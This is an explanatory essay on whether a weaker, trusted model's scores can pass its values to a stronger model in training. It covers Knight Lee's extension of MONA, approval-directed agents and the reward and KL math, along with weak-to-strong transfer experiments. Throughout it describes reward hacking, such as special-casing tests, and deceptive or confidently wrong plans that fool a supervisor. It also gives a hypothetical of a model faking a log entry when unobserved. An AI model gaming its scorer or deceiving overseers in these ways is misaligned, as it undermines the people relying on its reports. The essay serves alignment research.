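# Whether a trusted weak model's reward can pass its values to a stronger model

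## The proposal and the terms it needs

One way to train a very capable AI model is to have a weaker model, which developers have some reason to trust, score its work. The weaker model gives each output a number, and the training program adjusts the stronger model to earn higher numbers, using no other signal. Safety researchers are interested in this approach because people get worse at telling a good output from one that only looks good as models improve, and training a model directly on real-world success rewards whatever succeeded, including methods nobody would have allowed. If the weaker model's standards passed to the stronger one, developers would have a more capable model that follows standards they already trust. Whether the standards do pass, and in what sense, is an open question.

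For example, a hospital is moving its appointment records to a new database. The *stronger model*, whose values nobody trusts in advance, proposes copying the records overnight, checking the copy against the original, and keeping the old database running for a week. The *supervisor*, the trusted and weaker model, gives this plan 8 out of 10. The stronger model also proposes deleting the old database at once to save storage fees, and the supervisor gives that a 3. The training program then changes the stronger model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to propose plans like the careful one and less likely to propose plans like the hasty one.

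Later the hospital carries out the migration, which may go well or lose a thousand appointments. The result affects the stronger model only if the supervisor foresaw it when giving the 8, or if someone later retrains the supervisor and it then scores such plans differently. The *score* is the number the supervisor gives, and the *result* is what happens when someone acts on the output. *Approval* is a score the supervisor gives for how good the step seems, before anyone knows the result.

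### Vocabulary from reinforcement learning

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the network itself is the policy. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and each output is a draw from those probabilities. *Reinforcement learning* changes a policy by trial. The model produces several outputs, a person or program gives each one a numerical score (the *reward*), and an update to the weights makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward ones less so. The scorer only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than producing one. This is the reason to expect that a stronger model could learn something useful from a weaker one's scores. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting far from the *reference model*, a copy of it from before this training began.

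Here the reward is the supervisor's score, which can come from two kinds of program. A *reward model* is a network trained on recorded preferences, typically people's choices between two answers to the same question, to give a text a single score. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions, such as "rate this plan from 1 to 10 and mark down any step that nobody could undo". A reward model's standards come mostly from its preference data, while a judge's come from its training data and the wording of its instructions. A developer can therefore revise a judge's standards in an afternoon by rewriting the instructions, but a cleverly worded output may also sway them.

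*Reward hacking* means getting a high score through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, worry most about hacks that unfold over many steps, where a plan earns high reward and no human can tell that anything is wrong with it. A hack can also happen in a single step. In a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah mention a model that sometimes responded to a programming task by writing a long if-else statement with a special case for each test. In the hospital example, a plan might describe its check of the copied records in confident detail, though a close reading would show that the check compares a file with itself. A supervisor that misses this gives the plan a 9, and training then makes such plans more common. The related term *over-optimisation* refers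 to training past the point where a higher score still means a better output.

### The claim

In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent learns from one step at a time. An overseer rewards each step for how useful it seems for the future, without checking what it leads to. In early 2025 a reader, Knight Lee, suggested a generalisation in the comments under the post (collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of Knight Lee's Comments + Replies*). A relatively trusted but weaker model would make the decisions. A stronger, untrusted model would offer it ideas and earn reward for whether the weaker model liked them, regardless of how well the weaker model then did. The weaker model could ask follow-up questions, alter an idea or refuse it as unethical, and could learn over time which ideas work.

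Another participant in the thread pointed out that the questions and alterations add little if the supervisor is *frozen*, meaning its weights stay fixed while the stronger model trains. The stronger model would learn to answer the questions in advance and anticipate the alterations. That would leave one model proposing steps and another scoring them, as in the hospital.

Lee's central claim came later in the thread, in answer to the objection that a supervisor trained on the task would learn to accept every suggestion. (The comment is unnamed in the surviving copy of the thread, but it compares MONA with "my version", so it is evidently Lee's.) If the supervisor did accept everything, every idea would earn the maximum score, and the score would carry no information. The stronger model gains nothing from the supervisor's success, so it would have no incentive to offer obscure ideas that work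 rather than obscure ideas full of "impressive sounding nonsense". A supervisor that needs good ideas therefore has to give high scores only to ideas it understands well enough to predict that they will succeed. On this argument, results affect the stronger model only through the weaker model's prediction of them, mixed with the weaker model's "values". Lee concluded that many of the weaker model's safety properties can therefore carry over "to some extent".

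A toy formula shows what "mixed" could mean. Let *p* be the supervisor's estimate of the chance that a plan works, *v* its opinion of the plan's methods, and *w* the weight that this opinion carries, and suppose that

score = *p* + *w* × *v*.

The supervisor estimates a 0.9 chance that the hasty migration finishes on time and a 0.8 chance for the careful one. It does not object to the careful plan (*v* = 0), but it dislikes deleting the only spare copy, as the hasty plan does (*v* = −1). With *w* at 0.6, the careful plan scores 0.8 and the hasty one 0.3, which correspond to the earlier 8 and 3. With *w* at 0.05, the hasty plan scores higher, at 0.85. The formula does not include what actually happens to the records, so that part of Lee's claim holds by construction. How much of the supervisor's dislike reaches the stronger model depends on *w*, but in a real supervisor nobody sets *w* by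 hand or can easily determine its value.

The word "only" applies to results that arise during this training. Before the scores are applied, the stronger model already has whatever its earlier training gave it, including a great deal of knowledge about what tends to work and possibly aims of its own.

The inference from a narrow channel to inherited safety is weaker still. A property of the supervisor can pass through the scores only if it affects them. A preference for keeping backups affects the scores whenever a plan mentions backups, and an aversion to deceit affects them when the supervisor notices the deceit. But some weak models are safe only because they lack the skill to do harm, and a lack of skill cannot pass through a score. The qualifier "to some extent" allows for all of this, which makes the claim easy to accept and hard to refute.

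According to Lee, whether the arrangement helps depends on how much easier it is to judge ideas than to have them. If good ideas are obvious once proposed, a supervisor with no reinforcement learning of its own might do as well as the best ordinary methods. If judging ideas is hard but still easier than having them, the supervisor may need some training on results, which is where Lee's version departs from MONA. Lee called both methods worthless if judging a good idea is harder than having one, because the supervisor is then in effect working alone.

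### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which do whatever their overseer would approve of. Farquhar and colleagues say in their post that they drew on his proposals. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes an agent that picks each action to score well on something like the rating, from 1 to 5, that people would give the action if they had just watched it.

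The case for this design is that an agent can very easily learn from data that people object to anyone killing or manipulating them, even though the finer points of human values are hard to learn. An agent with even a rough model of its overseer would then avoid such acts and ask when in doubt. An obvious objection is that the agent learns only to look good. The FAQ answers that the overseer should also train the agent to explain its actions in whatever detail the overseer asks for, thoroughly check a random sample of those explanations, and severely punish anything subversive. It says that getting comprehensible explanations of arbitrary reasoning is a major open problem. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer doing the checking is also more capable than the agent, an advantage that a weaker supervisor lacks.

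### Why trust the weaker model?

Another participant remarked that the proposal depends heavily on assuming the weak model is trustworthy, and Lee agreed completely. People can offer several reasons to trust a weak model, but each is an assumption about that particular model and could turn out false.

Lee's own reason for trusting the supervisor was that it would have had less reinforcement learning. Training on results favours whatever gets results, so a heavily trained model may arrive at methods that work for reasons no person can follow. Lee called such a model more "alien-like" and the supervisor more "human-like", and expected the supervisor to approve ideas that people find brilliant, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might produce ideas that people find baffling. This assumes that reinforcement learning is the main source of unwelcome aims. One commenter in the thread wrote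 that if light training is the only thing keeping the supervisor aligned, that is safer than heavy training, "but not a lot safer", and that a more principled reason would be welcome.

A second argument for trusting the weak model as a supervisor is that it learned mostly by predicting human writing. In doing so it absorbed a great deal of ordinary human judgment, including that one shouldn't delete a hospital's records to save on storage. But it also absorbed sales patter and excuses, so the argument assumes that the model draws on the better material when it scores.

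Developers can also inspect a model, by testing it on difficult cases or studying its internal computations, which is usually easier with a smaller model. Or they can point to its record, such as two years of answering patients' questions without a serious incident. But both kinds of evidence come from conditions that differ from those of scoring a stronger model. Training keeps pushing the stronger model towards outputs that the supervisor rates highly, so any blind spot in the supervisor will come up far more often than it did in the tests or in patients' questions. A supervisor with acceptable preferences may still be easy to fool. If developers retrain the supervisor along the way, the model giving the scores is no longer quite the one with the good record.

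A further objection to the whole scheme, from the same sceptical reply, was that any technique that keeps the supervisor human-like despite reinforcement learning might as well be applied to the stronger model directly. Lee answered that safety techniques may carry an *alignment tax*, a loss of capability in exchange for safety. Applying them to both models might lose too much capability, but applying them only to the supervisor would leave the stronger model's ideas as good as before, and the supervisor would keep the final say. That division of labour is reasonable if the supervisor can tell which of those ideas to refuse.

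### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose the supervisor deserves the trust and reliably gives low scores to any plan that risks the only copy of something. The stronger model might learn any of three things from these scores.

*Agreement in training* means the stronger model does what the supervisor scores highly on the training tasks. After enough scored migrations, it writes plans that keep the old database until someone has checked the new one.

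*Agreement in new situations* means that the model also does what the supervisor would approve of on tasks the supervisor never scored. For example, a model managing a laboratory's freezers, a job unlike anything in its training, might be asked to ship the last vial of a cell line to another institute. It will propose growing a second vial first if the preference has generalised, but will ship the vial if it learned only the narrower habit of keeping old databases for a week.

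*Shared aims* means that the stronger model pursues what the supervisor values even when no score depends on it. Suppose the same model runs the laboratory over a holiday and knows that nobody will ever score its work. Growing a second vial takes days, much longer than writing in the log that one exists. A model that shares the supervisor's aim grows the vial, while one that learned to produce whatever a supervisor would approve of may only write the log entry. The two could have behaved identically until the holiday.

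Lee does not specify which of these the claim means. The argument about incentives applies most directly to agreement in training, since it concerns which behavior earns high scores. Developers who want to use the stronger model outside its training tasks need at least agreement in new situations. High scores during training cannot establish shared aims, because a model that cares about the records and a model that cares about the score can produce the same plan.

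The two models can also share aims without agreeing in training. For example, the stronger model might want to protect the patients' records as much as the supervisor does, but also know that the old database is corrupting them, which the supervisor hasn't worked out. It proposes shutting the database down tonight. The supervisor gives the plan a 3, and the next update makes the stronger model less likely to propose it again.

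## How the supervisor's judgment enters the stronger model

The hospital's managers want every department to book through the new database by the end of the month, and they ask the stronger model for a plan. Plan A is to explain the change honestly and offer each department a training session, and 60% of departments would switch in time. Plan B is to announce, falsely, that the old database will stop working on the 20th, and 90% would switch. Plan C is a long list of changes to the order in which shared calendars refresh. Every department would switch, but the supervisor cannot understand why.

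As in the earlier toy formula, the score is the supervisor's predicted result plus its rating of the methods. The supervisor predicts 0.6 for plan A and 0.9 for plan B, both correctly, but only 0.3 for plan C. It detects the lie in B and subtracts 0.7, but makes no deduction for the methods of A or C. The scores are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

This split is a simplification. A real supervisor usually produces one number, and its dislike of a lie may show up as a lower estimate of success. The stronger model receives only the total, and scores of 0.2 and 0.3 don't show that one plan lost marks for dishonesty and the other for being obscure. Farquhar and colleagues also write the reward in MONA as the sum of two parts, an immediate reward and an approval, and they add that in practice one mechanism may supply both without separating them. They divide the reward differently, because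 approval in MONA is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves future prospects, which is already partly a prediction.

### Where the number comes from

To train a reward model on recorded preferences, developers need a rule that connects preferences to scores. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / (exp(*r*ᵢ) + exp(*r*ⱼ)) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ).

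Here *r* is an answer's score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers score equally, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. In the standard method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number per text. They then adjust the weights to reduce −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one), averaged over the recorded pairs.

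Developers commonly reduce graded ratings to a plain choice, which loses some of the original judgment. A person who slightly prefers plan A to plan B leaves the same record as one who is appalled by plan B. The strength of feeling survives only if it affects how often people choose A. According to the textbook, the developers of Llama 2 added a margin to the formula to capture this strength, and the developers of Llama 3 removed it because the gains had shrunk.

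The comparisons also don't reveal the overall level of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a request leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. If the pairs compare three ways of misleading the departments, the reward model can learn which is the least bad, but the comparisons contain no evidence that all three are bad. The model also assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only score differences matter. Scores therefore can't represent some sets of preferences faithfully.

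A language-model judge starts from written criteria instead. The textbook reprints instructions from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, which tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Developers can turn such criteria into a *rubric*, a checklist with points for each item. Assigning those points is the closest anyone comes to setting the weight *w* by hand, although the judge still decides whether a plan meets each item.

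A common way to combine the items is to add up their points. Shahriari, Som and Song (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that quite different patterns of verdicts can then earn the same reward. If effectiveness and honesty are worth five points each, a plan that works by lying gets the same score as an honest plan that fails.

The same rubric can also produce different results with different judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions under five judges, and the choice of judge alone changed its scores substantially. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better. Something specific to the judge therefore reaches the trained model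 even when the written criteria stay the same. However, the tests measured the quality of medical and scientific answers, so the difference may reflect the judges' competence more than their values.

A reward model or a judge could also supply an approval rating. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the rating to come from a prediction market or a whole research project, as long as it isn't based on the actual consequences of the step.

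In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that people would evaluate outcomes. In their approach, the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. They list as one advantage of this separation that developers can connect a more capable agent to the same reward model. A weak supervisor depends on the same separation, but has to judge plans whose outcomes it hasn't seen.

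### From a number to changed weights

The training program uses the scores to adjust the stronger model's weights by a rule called the *policy gradient*. For one output, the adjustment is

change in θ ∝ (score − baseline) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for the request and *y* for the output. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives this output to this request, and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) is the direction to move the weights to make that output more probable. The baseline is a typical score for the request. Training moves the weights in that direction if the output scores above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scores below.

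One common baseline is the average score of the other outputs sampled for the same request. If the stronger model samples each of the three plans once, plan A scores 0.35 above its baseline, plan B 0.25 below, and plan C 0.10 below. The update makes A more probable and the other two less probable, even though C would have worked best.

Subtracting a baseline from each score makes training less noisy, and it doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output being scored. But if all the scores are equal, as in the case Lee described where the supervisor accepts everything, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

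The supervisor contributes only one number to this formula, its score for the whole output, however long. The program computes the direction of the change from the stronger model's network, not the supervisor's, so the supervisor's reasons can affect the weights only through the scores they produce. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the same score multiplies the change for every token.

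Suppose plan B is 2,000 tokens long and contains one false sentence. One update against the plan lowers the probability of that sentence and also of the good sentences about training sessions. Training needs many scored plans to separate the false sentence from the good ones, because the good ones also appear in plans that score well. If every dishonest plan in training happens to be short, the stronger model could learn to avoid short plans instead. Scoring each step separately helps show which part of a plan earned the low score, but someone must then judge each step.

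### The penalty for drifting

Developers measure how far training has moved the model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π and a reference model π_ref, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words, it is the average, over what the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise

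average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Developers choose a number, β, that sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the scorer is perfect. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) warn in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* that if β is too high, the model stays so close to the reference model that training may achieve little, and that if β is too low, training can lead to reward hacking.

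The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula:

π_new(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(score(*y*)/β) / Z.

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the score and substitute it into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_new).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only if π equals π_new, so no other policy can do as well. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof along these lines and notes that researchers in several fields, including control theory and language-model training, found the formula independently. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. The formula can also be inverted to recover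 the scores from the trained model's probabilities, up to a constant for each request.

### Working through the three plans

Suppose the reference model proposes the honest plan A with probability 0.3, the deceptive plan B with probability 0.5 and the incomprehensible plan C with probability 0.2. With β at 0.1, plan A's weight is 0.3 × exp(6), or about 121. Plan B's weight is 0.5 × exp(2), about 3.7, and plan C's is 0.2 × exp(3), about 4.0. Dividing each weight by the total of 128.7 gives the new probabilities, which the table compares with two alternatives.

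| | Plan A (honest) | Plan B (deceptive) | Plan C (incomprehensible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Supervisor's score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Actual result | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| After training on scores, β = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| After training on results, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| After training on scores, β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Training on results nearly eliminates the honest plan and leaves the model lying about half the time. Training on the supervisor's scores reduces lying from 50% to 3%, so the supervisor's disapproval of lying has transferred. The supervisor's failure to recognize that plan C works has also transferred, and plan C, the best available plan, falls from one in five proposals to about one in thirty.

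Training on the scores gives the hospital a model that almost never lies, but it also makes the model's plans less effective. Before any training, the plans would have brought over 83% of departments on average. Training on the scores lowers that to 62%, while training on results raises it to 95%.

The supervisor's knowledge and its values can also change independently. If it had the same values but understood plan C and predicted the full 1.0, plan C would end up with a probability of 0.97. If its understanding of C stayed the same but it missed the lie in plan B, it would give B a 0.9, and B would end up with the 0.97 probability instead.

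At β = 1, the deceptive plan remains the most probable. The supervisor gives it the same low score, but the gap between the scores is now small compared with the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The change in odds depends on the ratio of the score gap to β. The gap of 0.4 between plans A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(4), about 55, at β = 0.1, but only by exp(0.4), about 1.5, at β = 1. Scoring plans out of 10 instead of 1 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. A supervisor's scores alone therefore cannot determine how strongly its values transfer.

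Some recent training runs omit this penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples. Without the penalty, the formula no longer describes the result of training, which depends heavily on how long training runs.

Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that uses the recent copy of the model that generated the training outputs as the reference. If each round of training reached its optimum and the next round started from there, the effects would multiply. Ten rounds at β = 1 would then give 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, the same as one round at β = 0.1. The penalty may therefore restrain the model very little overall, even if it looks strict in each round.

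The formula also treats each output's probability as if it could be adjusted separately. In a network, the same weights produce every output, so an update against plan B also changes the probability of other plans, including plans for other tasks. Sharing weights makes agreement in new situations possible, but the formula does not predict how far the effect of an update extends, or whether the other plans that become less likely are the dishonest ones.

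### What the scores cannot carry

A judgment that changes every output's score by the same amount has no effect on the trained model. In Zhang's equation for the optimum, β times the logarithm of an output's new probability over its old one equals its score minus a constant for that request. Suppose the supervisor thinks the hospital should not be rushing its departments at all, and takes 0.2 off the scores of all three plans. The constant also falls by 0.2, so the trained model is the same as before. The objection can make a difference only if one of the sampled outputs avoids the fault, for instance by suggesting that the hospital wait.

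A value also cannot pass to the stronger model if it doesn't affect the supervisor's scores on the training tasks. One supervisor might object to all lies and another only to lies that could harm patients. If every lie in training could harm patients, the two give identical scores and produce identical models. When the stronger model later writes a press release, where a lie might not harm patients, nothing in its training distinguishes the two standards.

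A value that never changes how the weak model ranks outputs cannot change which output scores highest. It may still change the gaps between scores, which with a KL penalty changes the stronger model's output probabilities. If the value changes neither the ranking nor the gaps, the reward cannot pass it to the stronger model.

In longer tasks, where the model earns rewards at several points, more differences between rewards have no effect on the trained policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for policies that favour better actions exponentially, like the optimum above, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when all their differences are of two kinds. One is *potential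 shaping*, which adds amounts that cancel out over the course of the task. The other shifts reward between the possible consequences of an action without changing its expected value. Even someone who knew the whole trained policy could not tell which of these rewards the supervisor had in mind.

Judgments about outputs that the stronger model never produces have no effect either. Suppose the supervisor would score an excellent plan D at 1.0, but the reference model proposes it only once in a billion tries. A run of a million samples would almost certainly not include it. Even if training reached the optimum at β = 0.1, plan D's probability would rise only to about one in six million. Likewise, the supervisor's strong disapproval of forging a director's signature has no effect if no plan in training includes a forgery.

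In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. In one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but its behaviour barely changed. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, which affected what it tried and therefore what it could learn. A supervisor whose score had no effect would have looked just as successful in this experiment, because the model was already avoiding mentions of nationality.

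Researchers disagree about how much the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. In tests on mathematics, logic, factual questions and code, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that the usual training recipe mostly preserved the range of problems the starting model could already solve given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this happens because training has no success to reinforce when every sampled attempt at a problem fails. But *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which training occasionally produced solutions beyond the starting model's reach, and argues that long training can make promising choices more likely even if they were rare at first.

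So "never sampled" describes a particular run, and an output that is out of reach early in training may come within reach later. The starting point can still decide where training ends. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs an example in which the right choice always earns the reward and the opposite choice can earn it half the time. A model that starts out poorly can get stuck on the opposite choice. Similarly, if the stronger model already tends to propose a certain plan, training could settle on that plan even though the supervisor gives it only a middling reward.

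### The information limit

A frozen supervisor that sees no results cannot pass them on to the stronger model. Two hospitals could be identical except that plan C would bring over every department in one and crash the calendars in the other. Nobody carries out the plan during training, so the supervisor reads the same text in both cases and scores the plan 0.3. The stronger model then gets the same updates and ends up with the same weights. Any information the trained model has about plan C's real effects must have been in the supervisor, the stronger model or the training tasks from the start.

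This is the most precise version of Lee's claim that results reach the stronger model only through the supervisor's predictions. Plan B's 90% success rate therefore doesn't encourage lying unless the supervisor rewards it, but the scores also can't correct a mistake that the supervisor doesn't know it is making.

The stronger model's earlier training is one of several ways around the limit. Its habit of proposing plan B half the time could come from reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded deception, and much of that habit remains at β = 1. If the model has already learned that plan C works, low scores make it less likely to propose C but don't necessarily erase what it learned.

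Results can also reach the supervisor through what it reads, even if its weights never change. A supervisor scoring the fifth step of a task may see what the first four did. It also sees a result if it runs a plan's code, or if it has another model finish the task and scores the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues had another model finish the task in the loan application experiment, and the model being trained again learned to hint at the applicant's nationality. Written criteria can also include information about the right answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method that generates a rubric for each question from the question and a reference answer, so the judge can mark against an answer it might not have found itself.

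Developers do see results, and they use them to choose settings. According to the textbook, teams often try several learning rates and keep the model that does best on a separate set of tests. Zhu and colleagues tried five values of β, from 0.1 to 5, for a method they were comparing with their own, and kept the one that gave a relatively favourable outcome. Choosing one of five settings can convey at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about the results. That is very little for a network with billions of weights, but the total grows as developers rewrite rubrics and repeat training runs.

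A small amount of information can still greatly affect behaviour. Suppose the hospital's developers train one model at β = 0.1 and another at β = 1, then keep whichever gets more departments to switch. The first gets an average of 62% to switch and the second 80%, so they keep the second, which lies in 43% of its plans.

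## Measured transfer of preferences and safety behaviour

The most direct test of Lee's claim would be to train a stronger model only on scores from a weak supervisor whose standards the developers know, then check which of those standards the stronger model follows. Experiments so far usually differ from this design. Some give the stronger model a far richer signal than a score. Others use a supervisor the same size as the model being trained, or measure only the supervisor.

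### Reading a reward out of a trained model

Several methods start by running the formula for the KL-regularised optimum backwards. Take π_new(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(score(*y*)/β) / Z, divide both sides by π_ref(*y*), take logarithms and multiply by β:

score(*y*) = β log [π_new(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)] + β log Z.

Z is the same for every output to a given request, so the last term doesn't affect which output scores higher. The remaining term is β times the *log-ratio*, the logarithm of how many times more probable training made the output. Anyone with the model from before and after training can therefore work out one output's score relative to another's without the original scorer.

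In the hospital example, training on the supervisor's scores at β = 0.1 raised the probability of the honest plan A from 0.30 to 0.94. It lowered the probability of the deceptive plan B from 0.50 to 0.029 and that of the incomprehensible plan C from 0.20 to 0.031. Multiplying the log-ratio of each plan's probability after training to its probability before by β gives 0.114 for A, −0.286 for B and −0.186 for C. Plan A is 0.4 ahead of B and 0.3 ahead of C, the same gaps as in the supervisor's scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3.

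Now suppose that this was a small model, and the hospital acquires a larger one that understands calendars better. It starts by proposing A with probability 0.1, B with 0.3 and C with 0.6. Using the small model's log-ratio as the reward for the larger one leads to

π_strong,new(*y*) ∝ π_strong,ref(*y*) × [π_weak,new(*y*) / π_weak,ref(*y*)]^(1/γ),

where γ sets how strongly the small model's change applies. At γ = 1 the larger model ends up at 0.74 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.22 for C. If it had simply copied the small model's final probabilities, C would have dropped to 0.03. The log-ratio passes on the dislike of lying and leaves more of the larger model's own knowledge in place.

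A log-ratio also carries much more information than a single score. Each token has its own log-ratio, so a false sentence in a 2,000-token plan can count against the plan without penalizing the good sentences around it.

But the log-ratio only contains what training changed, so any preference the small model already had cancels out. The good judgment that a lightly trained supervisor learned from human writing would not show up, and a supervisor with no further training would have a log-ratio of zero for every text. If the supervisor scored texts directly, its scores could draw on everything it had learned. The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. If training changed the small model in unintended ways, those changes appear in the log-ratio as if they had been rewarded.

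### Training a larger model on a smaller model's changes

In weak-to-strong preference optimisation (WSPO), Zhu and colleagues take a fixed set of texts and adjust the larger model until its log-ratio, multiplied by γ, matches the smaller model's. The larger model generates no text and receives no scores during this training, so this is not reinforcement learning.

In their main experiment, they first trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on a public preference dataset using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They then transferred the resulting change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they also trained the 7B model with DPO on the same preferences. The table shows the results on three tests of open-ended conversation. The first two report how often a model's answers beat a rival's, and the third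 gives a score.

| | 1.5B before | 1.5B after DPO | 7B before | 7B after DPO | 7B after WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 2.4% | 4.0% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 49.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 5.3% | 8.9% | 30.7% | 32.1% | 47.0% |
| MT-Bench | 5.05 | 5.60 | 7.19 | 7.26 | 7.33 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the larger model amplifies the alignment it receives, but the evidence varies by benchmark and by how the gains are measured. On Arena-Hard, the small model gained 1.6 percentage points and the large one 9.9. But gaining a point is much harder at a 2% win rate than at 40%, and the small model's odds of winning rose by 69%, compared with 49% for the large model. On AlpacaEval 2, the odds rose by 75% for the small model and 100% for the large one, which does look like amplification. On MT-Bench, the small model gained more. The comparison with DPO is more convincing,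 because the 7B model learned more from the small model's change than from the preferences that caused it.

Some of the amplification also comes from the settings. In a separate test on dialogue, Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.1, which sets the larger model's target change, measured in log-ratios, at ten times the smaller model's change. They found values of γ below 1 gave better alignment. They say they cannot explain the amplification.

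Zhu and colleagues repeated the transfer from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. DPO had not improved that model's own alignment, yet its log-ratio raised the 7B model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard. A change too faint to notice in a small model's behaviour can evidently make a visible difference in a larger one. This change was beneficial, but a harmful one could transfer in the same way, and inspecting the weak model first might not reveal it.

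The test requests differed from the training texts, so the experiment tests more than agreement in training. But it tests agreement in new situations only loosely, because separate judges decided which answers were good, and nobody checked whether the 7B model's choices matched what the 1.5B model would have preferred. Truthfulness is the closest the experiment comes to measuring a safety property. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 7B model's score rose from 41 to 47, compared with 28.5 for the untrained small model. Zhu and colleagues did not consider safety or honesty when designing the method. They leave to future research the arrangement Lee described, in which the weak model serves as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

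*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-ratio on text that the larger model writes itself. At each point in an answer, the method rewards each of the larger model's most likely next tokens according to how much reinforcement learning had raised the small model's probability of choosing it.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised the accuracy of Feng and colleagues' small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, from 28.5% to 51.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Transferring this change to Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight graphics processors. The trained small model was already slightly better than Qwen3-1.7B, so this result is not strictly weak-to-strong. Two models that started ahead of the trained small model also improved, R1-Distill-7B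 from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. Training R1-Distill-7B to imitate the small model's final behaviour instead lowered its accuracy to about 50%.

The small model had learned a skill from correct answers, and the larger model acquired it from the small model. The experiment shows that a weaker model's log-ratio can improve a stronger one on problems it hasn't trained on, but it doesn't show whether honesty or care would transfer the same way.

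Feng and colleagues also varied how long the larger model's answers could be during training. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the model moved further in the small model's direction than with 2,000, but its average accuracy on two years of the competition was lower, at 45.6% against 48.8%. They suggest that late in a long answer the text no longer resembles anything the small models would write, so their log-ratio becomes large but unreliable. The best strength for the KL penalty also differed between pairs of models. In a mathematics test, developers can see accuracy drop and stop training. If the log-ratio carried a preference for honest plans, they would need another way to detect that it had become unreliable.

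### Steering without training

The log-ratio can also guide a larger model without changing its weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), Zhou, Liu and colleagues have the large model write several continuations of a few tokens each. They keep those with the highest log-ratio between two small models, one tuned and one untuned, and repeat until the answer is complete.

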